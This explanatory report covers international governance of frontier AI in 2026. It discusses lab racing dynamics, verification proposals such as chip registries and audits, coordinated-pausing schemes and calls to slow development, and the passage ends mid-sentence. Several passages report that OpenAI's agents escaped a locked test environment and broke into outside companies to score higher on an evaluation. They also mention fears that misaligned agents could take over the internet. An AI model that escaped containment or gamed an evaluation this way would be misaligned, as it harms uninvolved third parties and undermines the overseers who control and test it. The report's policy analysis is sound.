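# Global governance of frontier AI and its links to community-level action

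## Why frontier AI raises both a global and a local problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models and are known in the field as laboratories. Training takes advanced chips, large data centres and a great deal of money. Schools, hospitals, firms and public offices around the world then use the models for ordinary tasks, a spread called diffusion.

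Attempts to govern frontier AI are both global and local. At the global level, national governments and laboratories look for limits that none of them can set alone. Community-level action is what local governments, local institutions and residents do about the AI they use or live beside. In federal countries, state governments sit between the community and national levels.

### The laboratories and the powers in late 2026

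Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Since September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei wants legislation, and in the meantime Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee.

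OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its value at about $1.25 trillion and its commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion, compared with $895 billion for Anthropic. Even if this one commentator's figures are far off, both companies have committed to spending that only rapid growth can cover. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra model on 17 November, eight days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told White House officials that development may need to slow.

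The other leading American companies are Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 over the year. The number of releases is a poor measure of gains in capability, but it doesn't suggest a slowdown.

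China's leading laboratories include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Many of their flagship models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights (the numbers set in training that make a model work) and run the model on their own machines. However, Alibaba kept its November model, Qwen4-Max, closed. According to VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, which draws on Stanford University's AI Index, the best American model led its Chinese rival by only about 2.7% in March 2026.

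The United States has a far larger lead in hardware, with 5,427 data centres, over ten times as many as any other country by the same account. Its government, which in September adopted "super intelligence" as its official name for AI, prefers voluntary arrangements. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. He has still agreed to a channel through which the United States and China warn each other of serious AI incidents.

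China's government presents itself as the champion of shared AI. President Xi Jinping offered developing countries help with their AI capabilities in July and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the chamber's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes the same policy as a plan to make other countries dependent. Both accounts can be right, because a free model can help a clinic that could afford no other and also make the clinic dependent on the model's supplier.

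The European Union has binding rules, with special obligations for the most capable general-purpose models. India cares more about who gets access to frontier models and on what terms, as GCSP notes of many countries in the Global South. India has also engaged with both China and the United States. It hosted the BRICS summit where Xi made his proposal, and La Notizia's *Usa-Cina, guerra dell'AI* reports that it joined the United States and eight other countries in an agreement to protect AI supply chains and sensitive technology.

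### Harms that cross borders and harms that arise on the spot

Some harms reach a country however well it governs its own territory. The theft of model weights is the simplest example. A laboratory may spend billions of dollars on training, but the result is a set of files, and a thief who copies them has the whole model without the laboratory's safeguards. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has asked five American companies for records of every known attempted theft. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, notes that few thefts have come to light, so this is mostly a future danger.

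Laboratories far more often report a weaker form of copying called distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Blocking suspicious accounts does not fully prevent this, because foreign developers also buy logs of conversations that ordinary customers held through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). China's government rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers.

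Cyberattacks involving AI have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a security evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Those companies had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. In late September and early October an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee, relying on public reports, attributes the breaches to an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea has its own AI law, but no national law can easily keep out software that anyone can download. The committee adds that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Its two Republican chairmen are campaigning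 for an American alternative to Chinese models, which is a reason to read their wider claims with care, but the point about safeguards applies to open-weight models from any country.

Automated AI research is harder to picture as a harm, but the worry is that AI systems will come to design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, faster than people can check the results. Countries that had no part in building such systems would still be affected by them. The Indian Express reports that METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Staff also told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and deserves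 much less weight.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. If he is right, as he may well be, the evidence that other countries would need to trust a slowdown could also speed up the race.

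Other harms arise where people use AI or where its data centres are located. For example, a school's marking software might underrate pupils who write in a second language, or a hospital's record summariser might leave out an allergy. A city's benefits chatbot might give the wrong deadline, so that a family loses a month's support. None of these failures requires a frontier breakthrough, and a treaty on dangerous capabilities would not prevent them. The teacher, the nurse and the benefits clerk have the information that would reveal the errors.

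Residents of data-centre towns have a different complaint. They share their land, their electricity supply and often their water with the machines, but may never use the models. Protests against data centres took place across the United States in July 2026, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered them alongside the OpenAI break-ins. Both stories stem from the speed of the build-out, but a planning board can act only on the data centres.

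The supply chain connects the two kinds of harm. A firm can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool have deployed Chinese models for jobs such as customer assistance and coding. A local buyer of such a product may unknowingly take on a foreign developer's choices. The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which small rural carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. These purchases were sensible locally, but together they created a national problem that no single buyer could have seen, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

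### Why laboratories race: an illustration

In a petition, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledge that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. Axios likened the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory in which two players each choose sensibly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

A small model with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Laboratories A and B each choose to pace or to race, without knowing the other's choice. If both pace, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose an authority tries to impose a penalty of 4 on any laboratory that races, and succeeds with probability p, so the average penalty for racing is 4p.

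| A's choice | A's payoff if B paces | A's payoff if B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, no penalty | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with penalty | 4 − 4p | 1 − 4p |

Without the penalty, A does better by racing whatever B does (4 against 3 if B paces, or 1 against 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. With the penalty, pacing is better than racing against a pacing rival when 3 > 4 − 4p, and against a racing rival when 0 > 1 − 4p. Both conditions reduce to p > 1/4, so above that value each laboratory does better by pacing whatever the other does.

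Racing gains a laboratory 1 in either column, so deterring it takes an expected penalty above 1. If the penalty is 2, p must be above 1/2. The probability p is the chance of detecting a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody then acts on it. If inspectors detect half of all breaches and the authority punishes 40% of those, p is only 0.2. The expected penalty is then 0.4, and a laboratory still gains by racing. This is why so much of the debate concerns verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

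The model is much simpler than reality, where there are more than two players and the authority may have no power over some of them. If a foreign rival takes enough of the market to cut the reward for joint pacing from 3 to 2, while a lone racer still gets 4, p must exceed 1/2. American laboratories make a version of this argument about China.

Nobody knows the payoffs either. A laboratory that values a solo lead at 6 will race against a pacing rival unless p exceeds 3/4. A laboratory that expects a joint race to end in disaster, with a payoff of −1 for each side, would rather pace than race when its rival races, even with no penalty. Much of the disagreement over pacing is about which of these numbers is closest to the truth.

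The largest gap is the lack of an international authority over AI laboratories. No body can fine both American and Chinese laboratories, and the American government relies on voluntary commitments even at home.

Anthropic's own conduct partly fits the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommends laboratories wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but that Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a 14-day wait. Yet Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although it faced no penalty for going ahead. Under the model, a lone laboratory should not do this. Amodei's explanation is that responsible practices attract recruits and customers, which the model would count as a bonus for pacing. A bonus above 1 would have the same effect as the penalty.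 The bonus may not be that large in practice, and a six-week delay is only a modest test of it.

### From an international promise to a user

Even if the penalty problem were solved and the powers agreed, they would still have to keep their promise to the people it is meant for. If they promised that serious AI failures would come to light quickly, for example, that would have to hold for a failure affecting a hospital patient.

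A promise between governments may be too loosely worded to bind anyone. After the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so there is no text against which to judge a breach. A promise can also fail because a country with a leading laboratory stays out of it.

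National law must then make someone responsible for keeping the promise. The legislature may never act, or a national government may use preemption, its legal power to override state law, to remove a state's stricter rule without replacing it. A law can also fail to cover the relevant system or incident. Several governments are converging on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training to identify the most powerful systems, according to GCSP, but the hospital's record summariser may run on a much smaller model. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, but a developer cannot report what a stranger does with a downloaded copy of its model.

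Next, the hospital needs a list of the AI systems it runs, a contract that obliges the seller to pass on warnings, and a staff member responsible for acting on them. It may lack any of these. If the seller has renamed somebody else's model, the hospital cannot tell that a warning about the original applies to its own software.

The last step depends on the patient or nurse, who must know that AI played a part, notice that something went wrong and have somewhere to report it. Many people use AI daily without knowing it. The report must then travel back up the same path, because a regulator who hears nothing from hospitals cannot tell whether a system is safe or its failures are going unreported. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the promise would reach the patient about 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power).

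Subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level able to do it well, helps in deciding who should do what. It would leave the choice of marking software to schools and the defence of model weights to national governments, since school boards cannot protect a laboratory's servers.

In polycentric governance, several centres of authority at different scales overlap and adjust to one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied this arrangement in the management of shared resources. With AI, it could let a hospital association warn its members about a faulty model while the national regulator was still deciding whether the law covered it.

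## Proposals for an international AI institution

In spring 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI proposed an international agency for the most advanced AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea. Within a year the search for a single institution had faded, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. Proposals differ on how many institutions are needed, but most borrow from organisations that governments built for other fields, such as aviation, vaccines or nuclear power.

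### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted the early ideas into four models. The researchers, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, do not claim that their grouping is the best one.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the technology's benefits and risks. Its main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments without telling them what policy to adopt. Some AI risks may call for joint action before harm occurs, and governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to act in time. Ho and colleagues doubt that there is enough research to review. For the IPCC's latest assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, and the study of advanced AI had nothing comparable in 2023. With so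 little settled science, governments could also more easily steer the experts they nominate. A smaller, less official panel might therefore work better. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel.

Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly check that they do. The checks could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to audits of national regulators, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does, to inspections of facilities, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Countries have a strong reason to satisfy ICAO, because others may close their airspace to flights from a country that fails its audit. Ho and colleagues suggest that governments could similarly refuse AI imports from countries that the new organization has not certified.

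An international institution that sets AI standards and inspects for compliance may struggle to keep pace with the technology and win states' trust. International standard-setting is slow, and an AI model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. States may also stay out because they expect rivals to cheat in secret or fear that inspectors will pass secrets to their own governments. Negotiators agreed, with difficulty, on inspections for chemical weapons, but failed to agree on them for biological weapons.

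A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced models for countries that the market serves badly, for example because no company has built a model that works well in their languages. One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative could also offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules. But a clinic without reliable internet or trained staff gains little from a better model, and Ho and colleagues are unsure that funding the Collaborative would do more good than other development aid. They also see no easy way to share powerful general-purpose models without spreading dangerous capabilities, since a model that can find and fix weaknesses in a power grid's software could also help someone attack it.

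An AI Safety Project would resemble CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. It would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to frontier models to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. This might draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can see how frontier systems are developed. The companies might also refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or work out how to reproduce it. Some research avoids this problem, since outsiders can test a model's behaviour without holding its weights and can study the inner workings of older, less sensitive models. Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators also suggests that the access problem may be solvable.

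Only the governance organisation would limit what a laboratory may do, but Ho and colleagues leave its powers vague. They mention monitoring as a possibility and say little about how the organisation would respond to a breach.

### Belfield's plan for inspectors and chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes combining national laws, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement and a joint project to train frontier models. The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The plan relies on control of advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and very few companies can make them, so whoever controls the chips can reward those who follow the rules and cut off those who don't.

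Under the national laws, a laboratory planning a training run above roughly 10²⁶ operations would first notify its government. As systems became more capable, it would also have to submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually wait for permission. It would have to show that it could protect the model's weights from theft. Data-centre operators would report large concentrations of chips and large jobs for foreign customers, so that nobody could train a frontier model unnoticed. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could block its release. If a laboratory ignored the rules, the government could halt the run, penalise the company and stop it from buying enough chips for another.

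The International AI Agency would check that countries enforce similar standards. It could begin by comparing what companies publish with what independent evaluators find. Later, auditors would check chips remotely by sending a randomly chosen chip a mathematical puzzle that an idle chip could solve within a set time. If no answer arrived in time, the chip might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Eventually, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen racks to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring features. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help its members share in the technology's benefits.

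The Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency's findings some force. Belfield would build it up in stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies enter every transfer in a registry, from the factory to the data centre to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Whoever last signed for a chip answers for it if it goes missing. Auditors make random visits to suppliers and data centres to compare the registry with the actual chips.
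3. Manufacturers build controls into new chips. A chip could prove its location, refuse to join a large cluster, or stop working unless it keeps receiving a signed licence. Several parties could also hold keys, so that a frontier run starts only if all of them approve.
4. Members sell advanced chips in large quantities only to countries that the agency has found compliant.

A country that joined would keep its supply of new chips and get some assurance that its rivals were following the same rules. If it broke the rules, it would lose its imports until it complied. Its existing chips would keep working unless they needed a licence, so the penalty would take time to have much effect. Belfield still expects the penalty to work, because chips go out of date within years or even months and a company that can't replace them falls behind.

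The United States would lead the joint training project, with its allies and the main Western companies as partners. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot and then decide whether to pay for a larger one. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, which gave allies tiers of access based partly on what they paid. The American government would probably take the main decisions after consulting its partners. In time the project might receive the newest chips first, and private laboratories would either join it or train smaller models. Belfield accepts that this would concentrate power further, perhaps reducing four frontier projects to one.

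| Part of the plan | Subject of the checks | Who checks | Response to a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National laws | Large training runs, security, finished models | National regulators and independent testers | The government halts the run, penalises the company or blocks the release |
| International AI Agency | Whether countries and companies meet common standards | The agency's auditors | The agency finds the country non-compliant |
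| Secure Chips Agreement | Where advanced chips are and who holds them | Auditors using the registry | Members stop selling the country advanced chips |
| Allied project | Joint training runs | The partners, possibly with the agency | No fixed penalty, but partners can leave |

The agency would have little to assess without national laws, and countries would face no consequences from its findings without the chip agreement. The chip agreement also depends on the agency, because exporters could otherwise favour friendly countries. The joint project would make inspection easier by gathering the largest training runs at a few sites, but the other parts could operate without it.

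Events since 2024 have weakened the plan. The American executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing, so the country with most of the leading laboratories has rejected the permission stage. Belfield thought that the agency would probably start without China and that chip controls would keep Chinese laboratories from competing at the frontier. The controls may have slowed those laboratories, but the best American model was only narrowly ahead of its Chinese rival in March 2026. Belfield also argued that costs in the hundreds of billions of dollars would push companies towards a shared project. By Parekh's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed sums on that scale without starting such a project.

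The plan also contains no credible penalty for the United States, whose government would lead the joint project and whose companies design the leading chips. Belfield considers whether allies could take their chipmaking, talent and energy to a rival project if Washington tried to proceed alone. He doubts the threat would be convincing, since the East Asian chipmaking countries rely on the United States for their defence.

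### What chip checks could catch

Belfield argues that verification is feasible mainly because the relevant chips and their suppliers are scarce. He and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Many steps in making them depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinates nuclear export controls, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Large training runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10²⁹ operations, which Belfield thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people.

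Belfield thinks that random audits would probably be enough to reveal a large diversion of chips, and a calculation supports him. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and auditors look for n chips chosen at random, they will find at least one missing with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose the registry lists 10 million chips and somebody has diverted 100,000 of them, the cluster size Belfield expected for the generation after GPT-4. With 1% of the chips missing, 300 checks would reveal the diversion about 95% of the time. If only 10,000 chips were missing, the same 300 checks would succeed about 26% of the time. Both results assume that the auditors can enter any data centre they choose.

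The location check relies on the speed of light. A signal covers at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometres away. Belfield writes that a chip smuggled to China would answer a few microseconds later than one in Europe, but the distance of around 8,000 kilometres would add at least 50 milliseconds to the round trip, which is easy to measure. A late answer doesn't prove smuggling, because a congested network also causes delays. The check would fail if a smuggler could copy the chip's secret key to a machine in the right place.

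These numbers are estimates, and none comes from a trial in a working data centre. Belfield leaves the on-chip controls to the third stage because engineers still have to develop them cheaply and securely. A laboratory might also avoid detection by spreading a training run over many smaller sites. He cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. A result from one small model is weak evidence about frontier training, but a determined government might accept a delay of that size.

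Falling training costs are a harder problem. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. By then, inspectors who monitored only the largest training runs would no longer be monitoring models of that ability, especially if governments raised the threshold for inspection over time, as Belfield recommends. Chip controls could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably not prevent it.

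Counting chips also does not show what a laboratory does with a model after training it. A perfect chip registry would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into outside companies in July 2026. Somebody inside the laboratory, such as an embedded evaluator, would have had a better chance of noticing the break-ins.

### Nuclear, climate and trade comparisons

Belfield recounts critics' three main objections to the comparison with the IAEA: governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but have no such agreement about AI, software is intangible, and the IAEA has itself failed. He replies that model testing will produce evidence about the danger, that training is a very physical process, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined the IAEA. The membership figure is evidence that countries accept the agency, not that its inspectors catch cheating.

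Belfield is right that inspectors could monitor a training run much as they monitor uranium enrichment, but the comparison no longer holds once the run ends. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so inspectors couldn't detect the theft by checking what remains, as they can with uranium. The IAEA also took thirteen years to agree its model for inspections. At that pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would not have inspection rules until 2040. When the IAEA finds a serious breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any penalty.

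The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to Belfield's chip agreement. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and, in return, get access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accept IAEA safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment attributes much of the treaty's success to conditions that AI lacks. Fear of mutual destruction gave the United States and the Soviet Union a common interest in limiting the spread of nuclear material, and other countries had no alternative supplier. Today a country that rejects Western conditions can turn to China's open-weight models.

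Countries that resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers might also resent similar privileges over advanced chips. Belfield expects that buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could object. They would have a stronger complaint than in the nuclear case, because advanced chips are used in hospitals, banks and universities as well as for training frontier models.

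The UN climate convention and the Paris agreement are more useful as models for reporting. Since 2024 the Paris agreement has required countries to report what they are doing about climate change, and the Carnegie Endowment thinks similar reports on AI standards could work even between countries with different values. However, greenhouse gases come from every country and build up over decades, while frontier AI comes from a few companies and changes within months. Having so few parties ought to make agreement easier, but an IPCC-style review would be nearly useless because it takes six to seven years. Outsiders can also estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

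Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must declare their subsidies. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that countries could declare their AI rules in the same way, perhaps to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The WTO's penalties suit AI less well. A country that wins a trade dispute may eventually impose tariffs on the loser. This makes sense because the two sides can put a price on lost trade and the loser can withdraw the offending measure, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once others have copied it. The WTO also shows the risk of depending on a single power. In 2019, its appeals body became unable to hear cases because the United States refused to approve new judges.

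### One central body or several

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for a system centred on the UN, on the grounds that AI risks cross borders and separate national rules cannot contain them. Academics from Beijing and Cambridge led the work for the conference, a Beijing-based organisation, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. To show urgency, the paper cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and growing public attention to AI may explain part of the rise. Even if the whole rise is real, it doesn't show that a central body would do better than several smaller ones.

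A central body would still hold companies to one set of rules, so they could not move to the country with the weakest ones, and it would give small countries a say in decisions that affect them. But the report also condemns export controls on technology, which Belfield's plan depends on. Supporters of a strong international body therefore disagree about the one tool that might give it power over a laboratory.

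The Carnegie Endowment instead expects a regime complex, a collection of overlapping institutions with none in charge. AI affects too many fields for one organisation to handle. Separate bodies can also have different members, so a small group of capable countries can act on one problem while the whole UN discusses another. Governments can begin with voluntary standards rather than wait years for a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that overlapping bodies can duplicate work and leave gaps, and that a government that dislikes one forum can go to another or start its own. Rivalry between the major powers has already fragmented the governance of cyberspace in this way.

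Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) are more enthusiastic in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They compare AI governance to the internet, where traffic finds another route if one connection fails. In their best example, the G7 group of wealthy democracies asked the OECD to study AI in 2016. The study led to principles in 2019 that 44 countries eventually adopted. After ChatGPT appeared, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced models, dozens of other governments supported it, and the OECD designed a way for companies to report their compliance.

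This shows how quickly a small group can spread a text. But the code is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the internet is also a cautionary example, because its engineers had to add security and privacy protections after the network had spread. An open-weight model with a dangerous flaw would be even harder to repair.

A small group of countries can sometimes create a powerful institution. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now lists countries with weak controls. Banks tend to reduce their business with those countries, so being listed hurts them even though the arrangement is informal. The Carnegie Endowment suggests rating countries on AI similarly to discourage investment in lax ones. Such ratings might influence a small country that hoped to attract data centres, but they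 would have little effect on the United States or China.

The two camps are partly talking about different tasks. Several bodies make sense for tasks such as overseeing AI in aviation and health. Aviation regulators know more about cockpits than a new AI agency would, and the World Health Organization already works on standards for AI in health. A limit on training runs is different, because the parties must measure the runs in the same way and accept a single judgment on whether someone has broken the limit. An inspection agency with a few members could do this within a wider regime complex. However, it would need both the United States and China, and Kerry and colleagues described the two countries' cooperation on AI in early 2025 as tentative and narrow.

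### The role left for communities

Ho and colleagues give communities a part in only one of their institutional models, the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would work with local businesses, charities and the governments of receiving countries to find out what people need. These partners would advise on how to use the technology, but Ho and colleagues do not propose giving them a vote on which AI models are safe enough to share.

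Belfield gives local governments no formal role. They appear indirectly, when he says the American government should help the joint project obtain land, permits and energy quickly. For the project, a town's planning process would mainly be a possible source of delay. But the town's planning office and electricity supplier would also hold records that could help inspectors find an undeclared data centre.

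The regime complex has more room for local action. The Carnegie Endowment counts C40, a network of cities that work on climate change, as part of the climate regime, so a network of cities could in principle be part of an AI regime too. Carnegie also cites the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries and communities share in the profits when companies use their genetic resources or traditional knowledge. A similar agreement could cover the data that companies collect in developing countries to train AI, although national governments would have the power to regulate that collection.

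Kerry and colleagues describe an existing local role in Brazil, where IBM and the University of São Paulo have adapted language models to two indigenous languages, Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu, with community leaders helping to guide the work. Those leaders can influence how the models handle their languages, but they have no say over frontier AI laboratories.

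## The laboratories' plan to slow down together

No international body can yet stop a training run. The laboratories have been working on a plan that could start without one. It would begin with outside evaluators inside each company and bring in governments later. Three years earlier, researchers had proposed another way for rival developers to slow down together. Their version was stricter in that a failed test at one laboratory would have halted similar work at the others.

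### Coordinated pausing

In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, asked what developers should do if a model turned out to have a dangerous capability, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. Writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, they proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
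2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
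5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be harder to meet than the original test.

Nobody can restrict access to weights that are already public, so Alaga and Schuett say participants should not release frontier models as open-weight. To take part, Chinese laboratories that publish the weights of their best models would have to stop doing so.

The scheme does not specify how badly a model must do to fail, or which other models count as similar. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but they might disagree about how to define "sufficiently". A low threshold could stop the industry every few months, while a high one could let a dangerous model through.

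Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce a pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Nobody, though whistleblowers and public pressure may help | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
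| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator |

They consider the mutual auditor especially promising because every company would face the same tests and it seemed achievable without a new law. Under a pausing agreement, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, and the earlier race illustration suggests it would if the lead was worth more than the fine. But a mutual auditor's decision could cost a company billions of dollars, so companies may not want to give anyone that power. If companies used different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up.

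In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only METR, then called ARC Evals, could do the job. METR now has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its role is to assess and report. It can't order a halt at either company.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In the employee petition of July 2026, reproduced by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask only that the American government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." automated AI development. They neither call for a slowdown now nor set a threshold for a future one, and their signatures do not commit their employers to anything.

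This restraint helped the organisers attract 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A count on 28 July, which Mowshowitz quotes, used staff numbers from LinkedIn and found 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%). Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent.

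About 96% of staff at the three companies had not signed by then. Some may have disagreed and others may never have seen the letter, so this figure is weak evidence of opinion inside the laboratories. The seniority of the signatories is more informative, since they know the companies' plans. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, although OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

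### Amodei's three steps

By September Amodei thought the time had come to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned with human intentions, might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own judgement, not a measured trend. He also argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

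His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

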